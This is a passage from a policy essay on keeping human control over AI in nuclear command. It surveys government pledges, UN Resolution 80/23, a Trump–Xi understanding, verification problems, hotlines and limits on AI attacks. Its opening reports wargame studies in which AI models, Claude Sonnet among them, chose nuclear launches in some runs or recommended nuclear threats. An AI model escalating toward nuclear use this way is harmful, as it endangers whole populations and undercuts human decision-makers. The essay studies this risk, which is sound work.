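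The models' written explanations are also uncertain evidence of why they acted. Payne's players produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but he acknowledges that it is hard to know whether the reasoning led to a choice or just accompanied it. In Touchent's English test with Alpha already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it didn't. This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the moral language prevented launches.

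The studies described here tested models without a human leader making the final choice. A leader could reject a model's advice, ask for another answer or show it to someone who disagrees, but people have followed bad advice from an AI that had seemed reliable. A frightened leader might also use the model selectively. If it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a question, a leader who already wants to make the threat and asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer that supports him.

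## Can states keep a human decision in place, and can anyone check?

The United States, Britain, France and China are the only governments that have promised human control over nuclear weapons. They worded their promises differently, and none of the four has agreed to let another country check its compliance. Russia has made no such promise.

### What governments have promised

Britain and France have made the broadest commitment. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of a resolution on nuclear command systems, quotes their promise to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" means the promise covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader, as well as the launch itself. The Biden administration used similar language about American weapons in its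 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

China made a partial commitment in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. The White House said that both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted that China had never said this before. But the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two governments did not say whether they would hold further talks about it.

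In section 1638 of the American defense act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty, and the principle concerns what happens after the president has decided. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026).

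### Who voted against human control?

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which Mexico had proposed, on December 1, 2025. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including systems that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Such resolutions are not legally binding.

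The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 118 states in favor of a text demanding human control, 9 against and 44 abstaining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The opponents included three of the four governments that had promised human control.

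Pravda.Ru, a weak source, attributes the nuclear powers' position to vague language that could restrict military development. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate, records related complaints from governments friendlier to the resolution. Switzerland voted in favor but said the text did not explain what human control would require for nuclear weapons in particular. It also thought one paragraph confused the risks of AI with those of any digital system. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between the dangers of AI and its benefits. Egypt instead regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear-armed states that rejected it anyway.

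Vague wording was probably not the only obstacle. The United States and Russia also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the December 2026 conference where the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

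### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen

The nuclear powers prefer to discuss the subject among themselves. In April 2026 an American official said that Washington had given Russia, China and the wider group of five recognized nuclear powers detailed proposals for reducing risks. But diplomats could not confirm that anyone had delivered a written proposal, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Pravda.Ru, citing the Arms Control Association, reported in November that the five were holding closed consultations that covered AI. Neither account describes an agreed limit.

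Before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Pravda.Ru also reported that the United States, China and Russia were seeking an agreement on human control over nuclear decisions. They did not announce one. In a declaration on November 19, the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text does not mention AI (Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

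Trump and Xi did discuss AI separately. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described their understanding on television, using the administration's term "SI", for superintelligence. As The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him, he put it in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
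- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would affect a crisis very differently. Under the first, a person would have to take part each time an armed drone chose a target. Under the third, an admiral could order a fleet to sea and then let its drones choose targets for a month, because a human had launched the operation. Most accidental clashes that could lead to a nuclear crisis would happen during operations that people had started.

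No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. China's state news agency described a much more general aim, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Less than two months earlier, Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The plan doesn't contradict Bessent's third version, though it would be hard to reconcile with the first.

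### Which machines would these promises forbid?

Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval a machine needs before acting, from a human "on the loop", who can stop a machine that otherwise acts by itself. Governments may mean either one when they promise human control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, found that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

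China and the United States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, Su and colleagues explain, the term refers mainly to the software used for command and control. The American definition also covers the infrastructure for understanding a situation and planning a response. The two governments could therefore make the same promise about NC3 but apply it to different equipment.

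The table applies the three main texts to some arrangements that could arise in a crisis. The answers are inferences from the texts' wording, since no government has published its own answers.

| Arrangement | British and French promise | US–China statement, 2024 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assesses a missile warning with no analyst checking it, and the president decides | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if the warning system counts as NC3 |
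| A machine gives officers in a bunker the authority to launch | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Unclear |
| A leader switches on a machine that can then launch by itself | Forbidden | Disputed | Forbidden |
| An autonomous drone destroys a radar that the enemy uses for nuclear warning | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row describes Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand, as it probably worked. Its officers would have decided whether to fire, so it seems to satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi. In the third row, a leader could claim he had kept control because he made the decision when he switched the machine on. The Straits Times reported that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries can't use the same phrase to justify different degrees of automation.

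A definition would help only with honest misunderstandings and with evasions that other governments can see. It would not stop a government from breaking its promise in secret.

### Why is such a promise hard to check?

Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count bombers, but neither can detect whether a launch order came from a person or a program. Schwartz and Horowitz think it would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify compliance with a ban on automated launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's weapons.

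Inspections might not help much even if governments allowed them. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a hidden automatic launcher, and inspectors would find such a launcher 20 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 percent. If inspectors would find it 90 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 1 percent. But inspectors that thorough would learn a lot about how the rival's nuclear command works, so the rival would probably refuse them.

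Hardware might be easier to inspect. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals to keep launch systems physically separate from networks that run AI, with one-way data links and mechanical locks that require two people to turn keys. An inspector could examine such a lock without reading any secret code. The owner could prove that the lock exists but would struggle to prove that a launch order couldn't bypass it.

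Timing makes this harder. Perimeter stayed off in normal times, so an inspector visiting in a quiet year would have correctly concluded that no machine could trigger a launch. A government could keep its promise for decades, then break it within hours during a crisis, when it would be very unlikely to let inspectors in. Banning the building of such systems, as well as their use, would be difficult because much of the equipment has legitimate uses. For example, the command rockets that could carry a machine's launch order to missiles in their silos could also carry an order from a surviving general.

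In brinkmanship a leader can also gain by appearing to have less control. A public promise of human control gives him a new way to do this, because he can announce during a dispute that it no longer applies. That would alarm a rival in the same way as putting bombers on alert, and would cost much less. Negotiators could require several months' notice of withdrawal, as many treaties do, though a leader desperate enough to automate might ignore the rule.

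The machine's purpose affects how serious the verification problem is. A leader who wants to frighten a rival has to tell the rival about the machine, so his threat reveals the violation, or at least a claim to have committed one. A leader who only wants retaliation after his death can keep the machine secret, as the Soviet Union did. Other states would therefore have a much better chance of responding to a machine built for coercion than of discovering one built for defense.

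Schwartz and Horowitz still favor a legally binding ban, because a government would face worse consequences for breaking a formal public commitment than an informal one. They would also require each country to write the ban into its own law. In a democracy, such a law could give engineers and officers a legal reason to refuse to violate the ban, and legislators a reason to ask questions. It would offer little protection in North Korea, where the law already calls for automatic retaliation. A treaty also looks unlikely soon because, according to VOA, Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

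### Giving leaders less reason to automate

Some safeguards don't depend on a rival's honesty. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that nuclear powers should strengthen their second-strike forces, because a government that is confident it can retaliate has less need for a dead hand. Stronger forces address the fear of a disarming or decapitating attack, which was the main motive in the Soviet case. They don't address the motive of a leader who wants a dead hand for coercion, and he might feel freer to make threats if he knew that his forces would survive.

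A larger arsenal may also frighten the other side. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. Chinese leaders may then feel safer and less tempted to automate, while American planners may see more weapons that could attack their own forces. Submarines and better-protected communications would reassure both sides more than extra missiles in silos, which an enemy could hope to destroy in a first strike.

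Governments could also give leaders more time. The Arms Control Association recommends moving away from plans that call for prompt retaliation, and agreeing that the only purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A slower response would give officers longer to recognize a false alarm. But a state that expects to lose a conventional war relies on threatening to use nuclear weapons first, so it would be reluctant to agree that they are only for deterring nuclear attack. Such a state is also among the most likely to consider automation.

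Advance notice of missile tests would prevent some false alarms. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes a notification agreement among the United States, China and Russia as one of the more feasible steps after Shenzhen. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. China has rebuffed calls for new ones, but it voluntarily gave the United States and others notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Notification would help both people and machines, since either could mistake an unexpected launch for an attack. It would not prevent false alarms caused by faulty computers or sunlight on clouds.

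### Reviews and hotlines

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular check of how a country's nuclear weapons could go off by accident, through misunderstanding or without permission. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. She points out that reviewers used to assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which may no longer be true. Reviewers might discover, for example, that two supposedly independent warnings pass through the same software.

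A government can carry out such a review alone and keep the results secret, so it doesn't need a treaty or trust between rivals. The Arms Control Association would add regular reports by military officials and independent audits. Secrecy makes reviews more acceptable to governments, but rivals then learn little about whether the weapons are safe.

Reviewers would still have trouble predicting what would happen in a real crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a crisis. He considers exercises and wargames essential but insufficient, and thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, under which officials hold back when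 they can't rule out a catastrophe.

Jiang proposed a hotline between the American and Chinese militaries for use after incidents involving AI. If an American cyber defense program unexpectedly disrupted a Chinese network, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered the disruption, or that American officials were still investigating, before Beijing treated it as an attack.

The existing hotline between the United States and China gives little reason for optimism. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" that had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explained that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which may take days. Automated systems that responded to each other's attacks once a minute could exchange thousands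 of attacks in that time.

A permanently staffed center might work better than a telephone that only senior officials may answer. The United States and Russia each have a nuclear risk reduction center that operates around the clock. On September 11, 2001, Washington used the link between the centers to assure the Kremlin that US defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China create its own center. If Chinese leaders approved a few standard messages in advance, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", duty officers could send one without waiting days for approval.

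The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had attacked on purpose would send the same one. The sending government could make the message more convincing by also stopping the program, but only if someone can still stop it.

### Keeping machines away from the enemy's nuclear command

Most promises about human control concern a state's own nuclear weapons, but an autonomous weapon could start a nuclear crisis by attacking another state's. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

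This limit would fill the gap in the last row of the table, at least for radars that belong to the command system. Neither government would give up much, since both could still order such an attack. But nuclear and conventional forces share many networks, so a program would need a way to identify the ones to avoid. A country could give its rival a list of these networks, but the list would show the rival where to strike if it later decided to attack them. The country could also claim that every network serves its nuclear weapons in order to protect its conventional forces.

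The limit would not prevent a deliberate attack by a person who misjudged how the enemy would react. It would also be hard to enforce after an incident, because investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. The limit might be most useful in peacetime, when it would give commanders a reason to program their weapons to avoid certain targets.

### Punishing automated threats

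Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that governments announce penalties, such as economic sanctions, for any state caught building an automated launch system. This is the remedy aimed most directly at coercion. Suppose a machine would raise a leader's chance of winning a dispute by 9 percentage points. A certain penalty would outweigh this gain if it did him harm equal to more than 9 percent of the prize's value. If there were only a one-in-four chance that anyone would detect the machine and impose the penalty, the harm would have to exceed 36 percent.

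A leader's announcement that he has such a machine is easy to detect, so other governments could punish the threat without first proving that the machine exists, which would also discourage bluffing. But a state that had already invaded a neighbor would probably be under heavy sanctions and have less to lose, and governments would have to impose new sanctions while it was threatening them with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO use wargames to prepare its responses to that situation.

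### Would a strict rule ban useful systems?

Some uses of AI could make nuclear forces safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies opportunities in areas such as planning and predictive maintenance, but says governments must preserve human judgment in critical decisions. Even Resolution 80/23 acknowledges that AI might help states verify nuclear disarmament.

A demand for human control over every part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could make these systems harder to protect. Software that defends a command network from hackers may have to block an intrusion in less than a second, which is too fast for an officer to approve each step. Forbidding such software makes the network easier to attack. But if the demand allows it because a human supervises the network in general, states could use the same reasoning to justify much more dangerous systems.

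States could avoid much of this problem by listing the actions that a person must take. The list could include confirming an attack, ordering a launch and transferring the authority to launch, and leave out maintenance and network defense. Su and colleagues recommend clarifying what human oversight means for different nuclear functions, and Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. States could still disagree, especially about what an officer has to see and do before his confirmation counts.

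Other critics think the promises address the wrong danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but that AI is already making war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly argues that efforts to regulate military AI don't adequately address the ways autonomous weapons and decision-support software could lead to nuclear escalation.

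The criticism of the statement by Biden and Xi is fair, because the statement would permit every one of those routes. But governments may be more willing to automate launch than the criticism implies, since Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger and North Korea has put automatic retaliation into law. A government that never meant to automate launch gives up almost nothing by promising not to, so such a promise is easier to get from Washington or Beijing than from a leader who expects to lose a war.
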